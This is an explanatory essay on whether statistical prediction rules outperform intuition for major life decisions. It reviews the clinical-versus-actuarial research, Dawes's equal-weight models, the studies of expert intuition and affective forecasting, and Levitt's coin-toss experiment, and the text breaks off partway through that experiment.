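# Can algorithms recommend major life decisions better than intuition?

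## What does it mean for an algorithm to beat intuition at a life decision?

Most people face a few large decisions in life, such as whom to marry, what to study, whether to take or leave a job, where to live, and which house or pension to buy. They usually talk to a few people, think it over and do what feels right. But millions of others have already faced the same decisions, and the results were often recorded. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have built explicit rules from these records and tested whether the rules lead to better results than unaided judgment.

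A hypothetical 34-year-old nurse is deciding whether to leave her hospital. If she relies on intuition, she might resign because she has slept badly for months, her sister thinks she should go, and she feels relief when she pictures herself at the clinic across town. Alternatively, she could enter her age, pay, commute, years in the job and current satisfaction into a program that compares her answers with those of several thousand other nurses. Those nurses filled in the same form before they decided, and researchers measured their satisfaction again two years later. The program predicts that her satisfaction will be 6.1 out of 10 if she stays and 6.8 if she leaves, so it recommends leaving. The two methods agree in this case, but they will often disagree, and then it matters which one leads to better outcomes across many such nurses.

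The second route relies on *statistical prediction*, also called mechanical or actuarial prediction, which means forecasting by applying a fixed, explicit rule to recorded facts. The rule may be a sum of points on paper or a machine-learning model with hundreds of variables, as long as two people who apply it to the same facts get the same number. The first route relies on *intuition*, which here means any judgment reached without an explicit rule for combining the facts, not only a gut feeling. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*, count informal contemplation as the alternative to an equation even when it includes discussion with others. A nurse who spends six months listing pros and cons and then weighs them in her head is therefore still using intuition.

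To recommend which option to take, the program needs more than a single forecast. It needs a forecast for each option and a decision about what to maximise. It also needs some assurance that leaving itself makes the difference, and that the nurses who left were not just more cheerful to begin with.

### The popular claim

In *Don't Trust Your Gut* (2022), the former Google data scientist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz makes the case to general readers for using data in life decisions. He advises people looking for a partner to stop competing for those with looks, height or an impressive occupation and to pay attention to psychological traits. He argues that the neighbourhood where parents raise their children matters a lot, and that most of the choices they agonise over matter little. He advises anyone who wants to be rich to own a business with some protection from price competition, such as a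 car dealership. His model is baseball, where clubs changed the game by turning to statistics. In an interview for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, he proposed a "Moneyball-for-your-life approach" to big decisions, which he thinks most people now make by gut.

In the same interview he conceded that he chose the title to grab attention. The more accurate version, he said, is that the gut can be reliable but people should also know the data. This is a much weaker claim. Supporting the title requires evidence that a rule does better than a person's judgment, while the weaker claim requires only evidence that people judge better with data than without it. The weaker claim also leaves people free to ignore the data.

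Much of what the book offers is also not a rule in the sense above. For instance, Stephens-Davidowitz reports that the median successful entrepreneur is 42 years old. That is useful to a 40-year-old who wrongly believes she has missed her chance, but it doesn't predict whether her business will succeed.

### Which decisions count

*An investigation of big life decisions* (Camilleri, 2023) is the most direct attempt to list the decisions at stake. It defines a big decision as an explicit choice between two or more options by someone who knows that the outcome will have significant and often long-term consequences. This excludes illness, war and bereavement, which people don't choose. Camilleri identified ten features of big decisions from the answers of 62 people. Such decisions are rare, uncertain, costly, hard to reverse and long-lasting. They also take much thought, involve personal values,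 rule out other options, and affect several areas of life and several people.

He then sorted the decisions into 58 types under nine headings. He words one type "quit a job/position (or not)", because deciding to stay is also a decision. When 658 Americans aged 20 to 79 described the ten biggest decisions of their lives so far, 18.8% of the decisions were to leave things as they were, and an account of major life events would have missed these.

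The five most common types were starting a new job, getting married, pursuing a degree, having a child and buying a home. Career, education, relationships, relocation and finances together account for 4,667 of the 6,580 decisions in the study, or 71%. Data-based advice is a realistic prospect for these decisions because a decision can be rare in each life, the first feature on Camilleri's list, yet very common across a population. Most people marry only once or twice, so they have little chance to learn from practice, but a country accumulates millions of marriages. A *recurring decision* is one that many people face in similar form, so that past outcomes can inform the next case.

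For some of the biggest life decisions, it is hard to say what outcome an algorithm should forecast, and many people would reject the idea that an average could guide them. Camilleri's respondents reported 62 decisions to end a life, often by terminating a pregnancy, and half of the people who had made one ranked it as the biggest decision they had ever made. Taking up a religion also ranked near the top. Camilleri says his catalogue of decisions applies mainly to middle-class Americans and only to a lesser extent to people in other rich Western countries.

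Even common decisions need some preparation before a rule can be applied to them. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, which reassesses the psychologist Paul Meehl's comparison of formulas with experts, Recht (2025) stresses that such comparisons cover only questions with a few possible outcomes and machine-readable data. "Should I take this offer or stay?" fits that description, but "What should I do with my life?" fits only after someone has narrowed it to a few options, which rules of this kind don't do.

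### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose researchers have the records of 5,000 nurses and want to know whether their rule forecasts satisfaction better than the nurses do. They must test both methods on the same nurses. If they test the rule on nurses in steady hospital posts and intuition on nurses in failing clinics, the difference in accuracy may come from the difference in workplaces. They must also choose the outcome in advance, such as satisfaction on a ten-point scale after two years. Otherwise they can compare results for pay, health and job tenure afterwards and report whichever makes the rule look better.

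The test has to use new cases, too. A rule with enough variables can reproduce almost any set of past records, including their chance patterns, so fitting those records doesn't show that it can predict new cases. In a *held-out test*, the researchers build the rule on 4,000 of the nurses and judge it only on the other 1,000. Where possible, the new cases should also be later ones. Recht points out that populations change faster than people update their rules, and that a rule can lose much of its accuracy within a few years. A rule for nurses from 2015 doesn't account for the pandemic or the pay rises and staff shortages that followed.

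The last condition, equal information, is hard to meet for life decisions. Meehl separated the kind of data from the way of combining them. If the expert and the formula see the same file, any gap in accuracy comes from the combining. But the nurse also knows things that aren't in the file, such as that her manager is about to retire and that she dreads the night shift. A researcher can test the two methods cleanly by comparing the rule with a career adviser who sees only the file. Comparing the rule with the nurse herself is a less clean test, because she has more information, but it is closer to what she wants to know. A win for the rule against the adviser does not guarantee a win against the nurse.

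### How good is a good forecast?

The usual measure of accuracy is *validity*, the correlation between a forecast and the later outcome. It runs from 0 for a useless forecast to 1 for a perfect one. (A negative value would mean that the forecast tends to point the wrong way.) A formula that Dunlap published in 1994 converts this correlation into a probability, which is easier to picture. Suppose Ana and Beth are two randomly chosen nurses, and the rule gives Ana the higher forecast. If forecasts and outcomes follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that Ana ends up more satisfied than Beth is 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians.

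*CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (Wuensch, 2015) tabulates how often the rule puts the pair in the right order. It does so 53 times out of 100 with a correlation of 0.1, 60 times with 0.3 and 67 times with 0.5, compared with 50 for a coin toss. By a convention that goes back to the statistician Jacob Cohen, these three correlations are "small", "medium" and "large", so a forecast with a large correlation still gets one pair in three the wrong way round. For comparison, the heights of fathers and sons correlate at about 0.4 in a classic data set. A man whose father is taller than average has a 63% chance of being taller than average himself, according to *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019).

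If intuition has a validity of 0.1, a rule with a validity of 0.3 gets seven more pairs in every hundred right. The rule's total of 60 out of 100 will disappoint anyone who expects an algorithm to see the future, but for a choice that shapes decades, the improvement may be well worth the effort of filling in a form.

Ranking Ana above Beth, however, compares two people, and the nurse needs a ranking of two futures for one person. A rule might place Ana higher because she is cheerful wherever she works. Such a rule forecasts decently but doesn't help Ana decide whether to leave.

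### Better on average

Suppose now that 100 nurses give identical answers on the form, and that two years after leaving, 70 of them are glad they went. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for glad, 0 for not). Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 for every nurse scores 0.21, while a forecast of 1 scores 0.30 and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. No other single number scores better than 0.7. Improving on it would require information beyond the form that distinguishes the 70 nurses who are glad from the 30 who are not.

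Recht generalises the point, arguing that if everybody agrees to judge forecasts by their average performance, and the future resembles the past, the best forecast depends only on how often each outcome occurred among people with the same data. He calls this "metrical determinism" and describes the contest as rigged, because statistical scoring favours statistical methods. A particular rule can still be a bad one. Recht notes that it may use too few facts or too many, and that data about people are full of gaps.

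It also doesn't help the 30 nurses who left and regretted it. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that a rate of 80% in a group does not give any one member an 80% chance, because what he does depends on the pattern of his own life. A decade later the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered the same objection in medicine by arguing that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is worthless too. Hill's reply seems right, since the sister's advice and the nurse's memories of her previous jobs are also inferences from past cases, only fewer of them. But it doesn't answer Recht's worry that the person who has to live with a decision cares more about her own result than about the average. We can tell her only that if she has no way of knowing whether she is one of the 30, the figure for people like her is the best estimate she has.

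### Which outcome?

Whether an algorithm beats intuition may depend on the measure used. The invented figures below show how nurses in similar positions might have fared.

| Outcome after two years | Stayed | Left | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (0–10) | 6.1 | 6.8 | Leave |
| Yearly income | $82,000 | $76,000 | Stay |
| Duration: still in the same job | 71% | 48% | Stay |
| Regret: wish they had chosen otherwise | 34% | 22% | Leave |
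| Objective cost of the choice itself | $0 | $5,000 | Stay |

None of these measures is the true outcome that the others approximate. Income is easy to record but leaves out most of what people want from a job. Duration is convenient to measure for both jobs and marriages, but a miserable marriage can last, and some people leave a job early because a better one came along. Objective cost works well only when the options deliver the same thing, such as two insurance policies with equal cover. In his own book, Stephens-Davidowitz explains how to get rich but does not recommend trying, because in the studies he has read money brings little happiness. A rule that maximised income and a rule that maximised happiness would give the same reader different advice, and no amount of data can settle which she ought to follow.

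Satisfaction and regret seem closer to what matters, but they are self-reported. In Camilleri's study, people rated 61.6% of their own decisions "very good", the top rating, and another 14.3% "slightly good". Perhaps people mostly choose well. But memory also tends to soften bad experiences, and people grow fonder of an option once they have picked it, so ratings may have little room to rise even when a rule leads to better decisions.

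The same ratings can mislead about whether analysis works better than intuition. Decisions that people remembered as more analytical got somewhat better ratings. The correlation was 0.17, which by Dunlap's formula means that the more analytical of two decisions would have the higher rating in about 55 pairs out of 100. But respondents described how they had decided after they knew the outcome, and Camilleri warns that people judge a past decision largely by its result. He also does not treat a bad rating as regret, since some people value what a poor decision taught them and would not take it back.

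## Why do simple formulas often predict better than experts?

The case for formulas began in clinics and prisons. Freud's ideas had drawn Paul Meehl to psychology when he was a schoolboy, but his teachers at the University of Minnesota were strict behaviourists who trusted statistics. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, he turned that conflict into an empirical question. As Recht reconstructs it, a clinician and a formula receive the same facts about a person and choose from a short list of outcomes, predicting, for example, whether a man will break parole if released or whether an applicant will do well in law school. Meehl asked which would be right more often.

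He found about 20 studies that had made the comparison. In every one, Grove and Meehl report, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. (Meehl had scored one study for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

The earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men on parole in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as the type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, and gave a point for each favourable one. According to Recht, only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists were about as accurate as this tally when they predicted that a man would stay out of trouble. But when they predicted that a man would break parole, they were right only 30% of the time, compared with 51% for the tally. They also left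 many cases undecided.

A 1943 study by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin comes closer to an ordinary life decision. He asked counsellors to predict the grades of new college students. They had each student's aptitude score, high-school record, personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about home and hobbies, and an interview. Sarbin's equation used only the aptitude score and high-school record. It predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better, so the extra information doesn't seem to have helped the counsellors.

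### A count of 136 studies

William Grove and four colleagues published the standard tally of studies comparing human judgment with formulas, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, in 2000. They accepted studies in English from the 1920s onwards that forecast human behaviour or health and reported the accuracy of at least one human judgment and one mechanical rule for the same people. They excluded comparisons in which clinicians could skip hard cases but the formula had to forecast all of them. They also required that both methods have the same information, or that one have a subset of the other's. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less.

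The 136 studies contained 617 comparisons, on outcomes including college grades, recovery from cancer and business failure. The human judges included novices and medical specialists. For each study, the team took the median gap between human and formula, and counted it as notable only if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. By that standard, the formulas did better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the human judges did better in 8. (Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of the same studies gives 64, 64 and 8.) On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

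The most common result was therefore a tie, which the slogan "formulas beat experts" leaves out. Grove and Meehl argue that an institution should count ties in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. That argument is weaker for someone making a single decision who is willing to spend months on it.

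The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no field or profession in common. Grove and Meehl attributed their results to chance and to the clinicians having extra information, though eight studies are too few to rule out many other explanations. More experience or training did little to close the gap between clinicians and formulas. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview, perhaps because interviews leave such a vivid impression that clinicians give too little weight to better but less memorable evidence.

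A later count, published by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, also favoured statistical methods. Recht reports that these methods did better than clinicians in 52% of its 48 predictions, about as well in 38% and worse in 10%.

### An admissions committee against three numbers

The psychologist Robyn Dawes thought that even a very crude formula could be good enough. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) takes its main example from graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. In 1969, faculty members rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, from 5 for "outstanding" down to 1 for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty. Dawes wanted to know what could have predicted these ratings when the students were admitted.

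The admissions committee's own ratings had a validity of 0.19. Dawes then tried a regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases. He used each student's score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE, a standard entrance test), undergraduate grade point average (GPA), and the selectivity of their college. The regression's validity was 0.38 on students not used to fit the weights. When he weighted the three facts equally instead, validity rose to 0.48. By Dunlap's formula, the committee would rank about 56 of every 100 pairs of students correctly, compared with about 62 for the fitted weights and 66 for the equal weights.

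The committee's figure is much less certain than the other two. Its rating scale had changed slightly from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval around 0.19 runs from roughly −0.24 to 0.56, which includes both formulas' results. The sample also contains only people the committee admitted, so any weak applicants it correctly rejected do not count toward its correlation. This probably lowers that correlation more than the formulas'.

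On its own, then, the Oregon example would not establish much. Its force comes from its resemblance to other comparisons that Dawes collected, in which the numbers are again validities:

| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
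| Grades of 90 Illinois students (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

None of these correlations is high. A dean who saw figures of about 0.4 for the formula and 0.2 for the committee told Dawes that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the dean was assuming somebody could predict the rest. Much of a career depends on events that no admissions file could contain, such as whether a student's research group falls apart.

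### Good cues, badly combined

Dawes argues that experts are good at picking out the facts that matter but bad at combining them. He cites a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors coded the features they saw and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival when Einhorn put them into a regression.

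Experts predict worse partly because they are inconsistent. A member of an admissions committee may care mostly about grades in the morning, then be swayed by a lively letter in the afternoon after reading three dull files. Researchers can measure the effect of this inconsistency by building a model of the judge. They ask the judge to rate many cases, then run a regression that predicts *the judge's ratings* from the facts in the files. The regression's weights represent the judge's implicit policy. The researchers then apply those weights to every case and compare both the model's forecasts and the judge's own with what happened.

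A model built only from a judge's own habits usually predicts better than the judge. Lewis Goldberg tested this in 1970 with 29 clinical psychologists, who used personality test profiles to tell psychosis from neurosis. By Dawes's count, 26 of the 29 models predicted better than the psychologists they were built from. Grove and Meehl note that the effect is small but that 15 studies had replicated it by 1981.

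A little algebra shows why. Treat each rating as the model's forecast plus a remainder, which covers moods, lapses and anything else the weights don't capture. If the remainder is unrelated to the outcome, it adds spread to the ratings without adding any accuracy, and

judge's validity = model's validity × correlation between the judge's ratings and the model's forecasts.

If a judge's policy has a validity of 0.50 but the judge follows it loosely, so that the ratings correlate 0.66 with the policy, the ratings have a validity of 0.33. These are the figures for the Illinois judges in the table.

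The result depends on the remainder being noise. Sometimes the remainder contains real knowledge that the file lacks, such as a broken leg that rules out a trip to the cinema, and then the judge can beat the model. Dawes knew of one published exception. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time and their models about 72%. Goldberg then reanalysed the data, correcting for some very skewed financial ratios, and the models beat 72% of the officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

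Experts seem to contribute by choosing the facts and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, more than by weighting the facts well. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each example. They fixed only the direction of each fact, so that higher grades always counted in an applicant's favour. As the random weights column in the table shows, these sets did about as well on average as the models of the judges.

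Practice doesn't seem to fix the problem either. In an earlier 1965 study, Goldberg told his judges immediately after each case whether they had been right. After 861 cases, they were still much less accurate than an equation that weighted four variables equally.

### Why equal weights hold up

Equal weights lose less accuracy than one might expect. Take two unrelated facts, X and Y, measured on the same scale. One person scores everybody as X + 2Y, and another uses 2X + Y. They disagree about which fact matters more, but their scores correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, as measures of ability often do, the two scores correlate at 0.93. Large errors in the weights therefore produce small changes in the ranking, as long as every weight has the right sign.

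In a small sample, fitted weights pick up chance patterns. Dawes's rule of thumb is that they need at least 15 or 20 cases per fact to beat equal weights on new cases. The results in his own table follow this rule fairly well. The psychiatric data had 861 patients for 11 test scores, about 78 per score, and fitted weights easily beat equal weights. The Illinois data had nine students per fact, and equal weights did better. Equal weights also did better at Oregon, where Dawes fitted the weights on half the sample, with about 18 cases per fact.

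Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, adds that fitted weights can go out of date, and gives investment as an example. Harry Markowitz shared a Nobel prize for showing how to calculate the best mix of assets, but split his own pension contributions equally between stocks and bonds. Harford cites later research estimating that, with 50 assets, an investor would need about five centuries of data for the calculated mix to reliably beat equal shares.

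Fitted weights are still useful. Across Grove's 136 studies, weighted formulas did best, and simple sums of raw scores did less well. In another of Dawes's examples, one applicant has a GRE score of 750 and a GPA of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the first applicant ranks higher, but only because the GRE scale has bigger numbers, which leaves the grades with almost no effect on the total.

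The solution is to standardise the facts before adding them, by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread. Dawes says viable applicants score between 500 and 800 on the GRE and have grades between 3.0 and 4.0. Suppose the averages are 650 and 3.5, and the standard deviations are 75 and 0.25.

| | GRE, standardised | GPA, standardised | Sum |
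|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A (750, 3.3) | (750 − 650) / 75 = 1.33 | (3.3 − 3.5) / 0.25 = −0.80 | 0.53 |
| Applicant B (680, 3.7) | (680 − 650) / 75 = 0.40 | (3.7 − 3.5) / 0.25 = 0.80 | 1.20 |

Applicant B now ranks above A. If the committee gave the GRE more than about 1.7 times the weight of grades, A would rank higher again. So the choice of weights can decide a close case even though it makes little difference to accuracy across hundreds of applicants. B would be entitled to ask why the weights are equal, and the honest but not very satisfying answer is that equal weights work about as well as any others.

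### Where clinicians keep up

Dawes wrote in 1979 that he could find no study in which clinicians had beaten a formula when both had the same codable facts. Recent medical evidence is much less one-sided. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians with models for predicting the course of an illness. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a patient who later had the outcome had received a higher risk estimate than a patient who did not. The median was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians. Of 124 direct comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the models and 35 favoured the clinicians.

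The models did have better calibration, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. That matters to anyone weighing a risk against a benefit, because a doctor can rank patients perfectly by risk and still estimate every patient's risk at twice its true level. But only four studies compared calibration, and the reviewers judged 39 of the 41 studies to be at high risk of bias.

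In a palliative-care study, *Are Prognostic Scores Better Than Clinician Judgment?* (2022), clinicians were significantly better than two of the three scores tested at predicting how long patients with advanced cancer would live.

Clinicians and an algorithm performed more similarly in a psychotherapy study. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (Pontén, Flygare and colleagues, 2024) used data on 138 Swedish adolescents who received an online therapy for self-injury. After meeting each patient, a clinician predicted whether the self-injury would have stopped a month after treatment. The clinicians were right 63% of the time. A random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, was right 67% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model used 44 variables, about one for every three patients,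 and the sample was too small to set aside a separate test group. A useful follow-up would test how well an equally weighted sum of four or five of those variables predicts the outcome.

In the trial, however, adding the clinicians' predictions to the model did not improve it, even though they had met the patients face to face. The clinicians were no more accurate when they felt confident, and they did not improve as they saw more patients. In his 1954 book, Meehl had anticipated that a clinician might claim to be surer this time, and he proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they say this.

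A formula can also be too inaccurate to use, whether or not it beats experts. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Only 6% to 17% of the people whom the algorithms flagged as high-risk went on to have the predicted outcome, and the algorithms were no better than older risk scales. This is largely because the outcomes are rare. If 2% of a group will die by suicide, and an algorithm flags those people ten times as often as it flags the others, only about 17% of the people it flags will die by suicide. The study did not compare the algorithms with clinicians, so its results are no reason to prefer clinical judgment. Divorce and quitting a job are far more common, so an algorithm that was equally good at telling people apart would be right about more of the people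 it flagged.

The medical review and Grove's count may both be right because the kind of information people have matters more than the amount. A doctor at the bedside has far more to go on than the few items in a prognostic score, but most of the clinicians in Grove's studies also had extra information and it rarely helped them, so the amount can't be the whole explanation. A doctor can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, which bears directly on the next few days, but a counsellor who learns in an interview that an 18-year-old is charming has learned little about his grades.

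The formulas may also differ. Medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades, according to Recht, so some clinicians may be compared with outdated formulas. The two reviews also counted results differently. Grove's team counted differences above a fixed size, with one result per study. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues counted statistically significant differences, often several from one study, and a small study can easily miss a real difference. These explanations are guesses until they are tested against each other. For now, it seems reasonable to expect formulas to have a modest advantage on average, and a smaller one where the expert can observe something decisive that the formula lacks.

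### Judging strangers and choosing for oneself

This literature mostly tests professionals, such as parole boards and admissions committees, who forecast what will happen to somebody else. A person choosing for herself knows things that aren't in her file, such as a nurse's dread of the night shift. She can also affect the result, since a student who is determined to finish a degree is more likely to finish it. But she has less practice than a counsellor who sees hundreds of students, and she is probably hoping for a particular answer.

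The studies of experts can't show which of these differences matters most. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook, compares them with separate experiments in which people judge well when problems are presented in the form they usually take in daily life. It considers three ways to reconcile the findings, including that the experiments on experts are too artificial and that clinical work is unusually hard for the human mind, but reaches no conclusion about which is right.

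Individuals also face a different task from institutions. Dawes defends correlation as a measure of success by arguing that institutions mostly have to pick the best of many candidates. An applicant with three offers, like the nurse with two possible futures, has to rank options instead of people. Even Dawes's formula for marital happiness, a couple's rate of lovemaking minus their rate of arguments, applies only to people who have already chosen each other.

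## How well do people choose when they rely on intuition?

Some professionals have very good intuition, though many experts do no better than a simple formula. In a 1993 study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections in babies before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how. When researchers took them through particular cases, the nurses identified a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

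The psychologist Gary Klein spent his career studying experts such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his showing how often intuition fails. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. Both regard skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory. Skilled intuition therefore requires a situation with regular cues to what will happen, and a person who has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them.

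A burning building meets the first condition because there are probably early signs of collapse. A share price doesn't, because it would already reflect any public information that could predict it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so his hunches came true because he infected the patients himself.

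Feeling sure is a poor guide to whether the conditions for reliable intuition hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments barely predicted performance there, but he felt just as sure when he assessed the next candidates.

Kahneman and Klein write about judgments that come to mind automatically. The same conditions seem to apply to slow deliberation, because a person who weighs pros and cons needs to have learned how much each matters.

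### Marriage, career and house

Marriage fails the second condition badly. Suppose a trait in a partner correlates at 0.3 with happiness ten years later. A researcher would need data on about 85 couples to have an 80% chance of detecting the link. Someone who marries twice and watches a dozen friends' marriages from the outside is very unlikely to learn of it from experience. The feedback also takes years to arrive, and she never finds out how marrying someone else would have turned out.

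People get more practice at choosing jobs than at many other major decisions. Most hold several jobs, and they soon find out whether they like the daily tasks. But they learn little about the offers they turned down, and practice may not be enough if the information they have when choosing is a poor guide to how a job will turn out. A 1992 review cited by Kahneman and Klein found that livestock judges and test pilots were among the professionals who performed well. Experienced personnel selectors and college admissions officers performed poorly, even though they see far more careers begin than any one worker does.

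When people buy a house, intuition is more reliable for some judgments than for others. Damp and cracked walls are consistent signs of problems, and a surveyor sees hundreds of houses, so a surveyor's hunch about a wall deserves some weight. The buyer's intuition is less reliable, because she may buy only two or three houses in her life and a viewing on a sunny Saturday tells her little about how the commute will feel in February.

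Kahneman and Klein think professionals typically have expert intuition for some of their tasks but not others, which they call "fractionated expertise." The same is probably true in private life. People can often hear tiredness in a familiar voice, and couples know things about their relationship that strangers don't, but noticing that a partner is unhappy tonight is a different skill from predicting how the relationship will go over the next twenty years.

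None of this proves that a formula would do better. If there are few cues to how a marriage will turn out, a formula will also have little information to predict from, no matter how many marriages it is based on.

### Predicting one's own feelings

Even a buyer who knows everything about a house has to predict how she will feel living in it. Psychologists call this affective forecasting. Their best-known finding is the impact bias, a tendency to overestimate how much events will affect one's happiness. People concentrate on the event and forget what else will fill their days, an error called focalism. They also underestimate how quickly they will adapt.

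An experiment by Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, shows both the error and a problem with measuring it. Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, they asked students how happy they would be a few days after it if Barack Obama won. Among the 394 students analysed, Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, and John McCain's supporters about 3.

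After Obama won, the researchers asked roughly half of the students how happy they were in general. Compared with their own predictions, McCain's supporters were happier by 1.44 standard deviations and Obama's supporters were less happy by 0.48. The correlation between forecasts and later happiness was only 0.30.

The researchers asked the other students how happy they were *about Obama's election*. This time McCain's supporters felt as they had predicted, Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had expected, and the correlation between predicted and actual feelings was 0.89. That correlation somewhat overstates the students' skill at forecasting, because anyone who knew which candidate each student supported could have predicted much of the difference in their feelings.

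Levine and colleagues suspected that many people misunderstand the usual question. They asked another 99 students how happy they would feel "in general" if their candidate won the next election. Three-quarters took this to mean how they would feel when the result came to mind. In a study of exam grades, two extra questions that clarified the meaning made forecasts less extreme. Students who got only the usual question predicted a happiness of 8.4 out of 9 for the week after a better grade than expected, while those who answered the extra questions first predicted 7.4.

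In a pooled analysis of 84 studies with 9,870 participants, people overestimated how strongly they would feel after an event by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers later asked how they felt in general. The overestimate was 0.37 standard deviations when researchers asked after a delay how they felt about the event itself, and about zero when researchers asked about the event immediately.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that this analysis left out contrary studies, miscoded others and combined conditions designed to have opposite effects. They recalculated the 0.37 as 0.53. They recalculated the zero as 0.50, or as 0.35 when they excluded the most disputed studies. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, replied that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded studies selectively.

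They also ran a new experiment, because the two sides disagreed about what counts as "immediately". People who had read only a summary of an article about a child's death predicted that they would rate how bad they felt at 4.9 out of 9 after reading all of it. Those who read the article and answered at once reported 4.3, which was not significantly different. Those who watched a neutral two-minute video between reading and answering reported 2.9, so a short distraction was enough to produce a large error.

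Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change how they feel in general, and this is the error that matters for most life decisions. A homeowner spends little of the year thinking about her house. When she asks herself before buying whether she will be happy there, she may be answering an easier question, such as how she feels when she pictures the garden. If so, the misunderstanding that Levine and colleagues found in surveys may also occur in real decisions. One possible remedy is surrogation, which means predicting one's own experience from the report of someone who has already had it.

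People who exaggerate how an outcome will make them feel can still choose well. If a graduate overestimates how happy two job offers would make her, but by the same amount for each, she will still pick the better one. Exaggeration may do more harm when the choice is between making a change and carrying on as before. A break-up is easier to imagine vividly than another year of the same relationship, and people who exaggerate how bad the break-up will feel may stay too long.

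### Letting a coin decide

The economist Steven Levitt found a way to test whether people stay too long. Researchers can't order randomly chosen couples to divorce, but people who are torn might let a coin toss decide, and chance would then determine who made the change.

In January 2013, Levitt opened a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin (*Heads or Tails*, 2020). He recruited them through the *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, Reddit, another economics blog, and articles in the *Financial Times* and *Forbes*. In about a year, the site had 165,000 visitors, who tossed roughly 23,500 coins. After he removed tosses with technical problems, mostly faulty email addresses, 22,511 remained.

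Visitors picked a question, such as "Should I quit my job", or wrote their own. They rated their happiness, estimated how likely they were to make the change, and could name a friend or relative who would answer later surveys about them. The site then tossed the coin. Heads generally meant making the change within two months, and tails meant not making it for at least two months. Levitt surveyed the visitors again later, receiving 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six months.

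People outside the experiment rated how important each question was. The important ones included quitting a job (2,186 tosses), breaking up (1,686) and going back to school (1,203), but not going on a diet or dyeing one's hair.

The coin toss influenced what people did. Across all the questions about whether to make a change or keep the status quo, people who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change after two months than people who got tails. On important questions, the gap was only 11 points at both two and six months. For quitting a job, it was 6 or 7 points.

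The visitors were also poor at predicting their own actions. Among those who had said they were certain to make a change, about 80% of those who got heads had done so two months later, compared with fewer than half of those who got tails.

### From the coin to happiness

On important questions, people who made a change were happier than those who didn't, by 0.78 points out of 10 after two months and 1.01 points after six. This comparison can't show that changing made them happier, because those who changed were also younger, less likely to be married and less educated, and may have had better alternatives.

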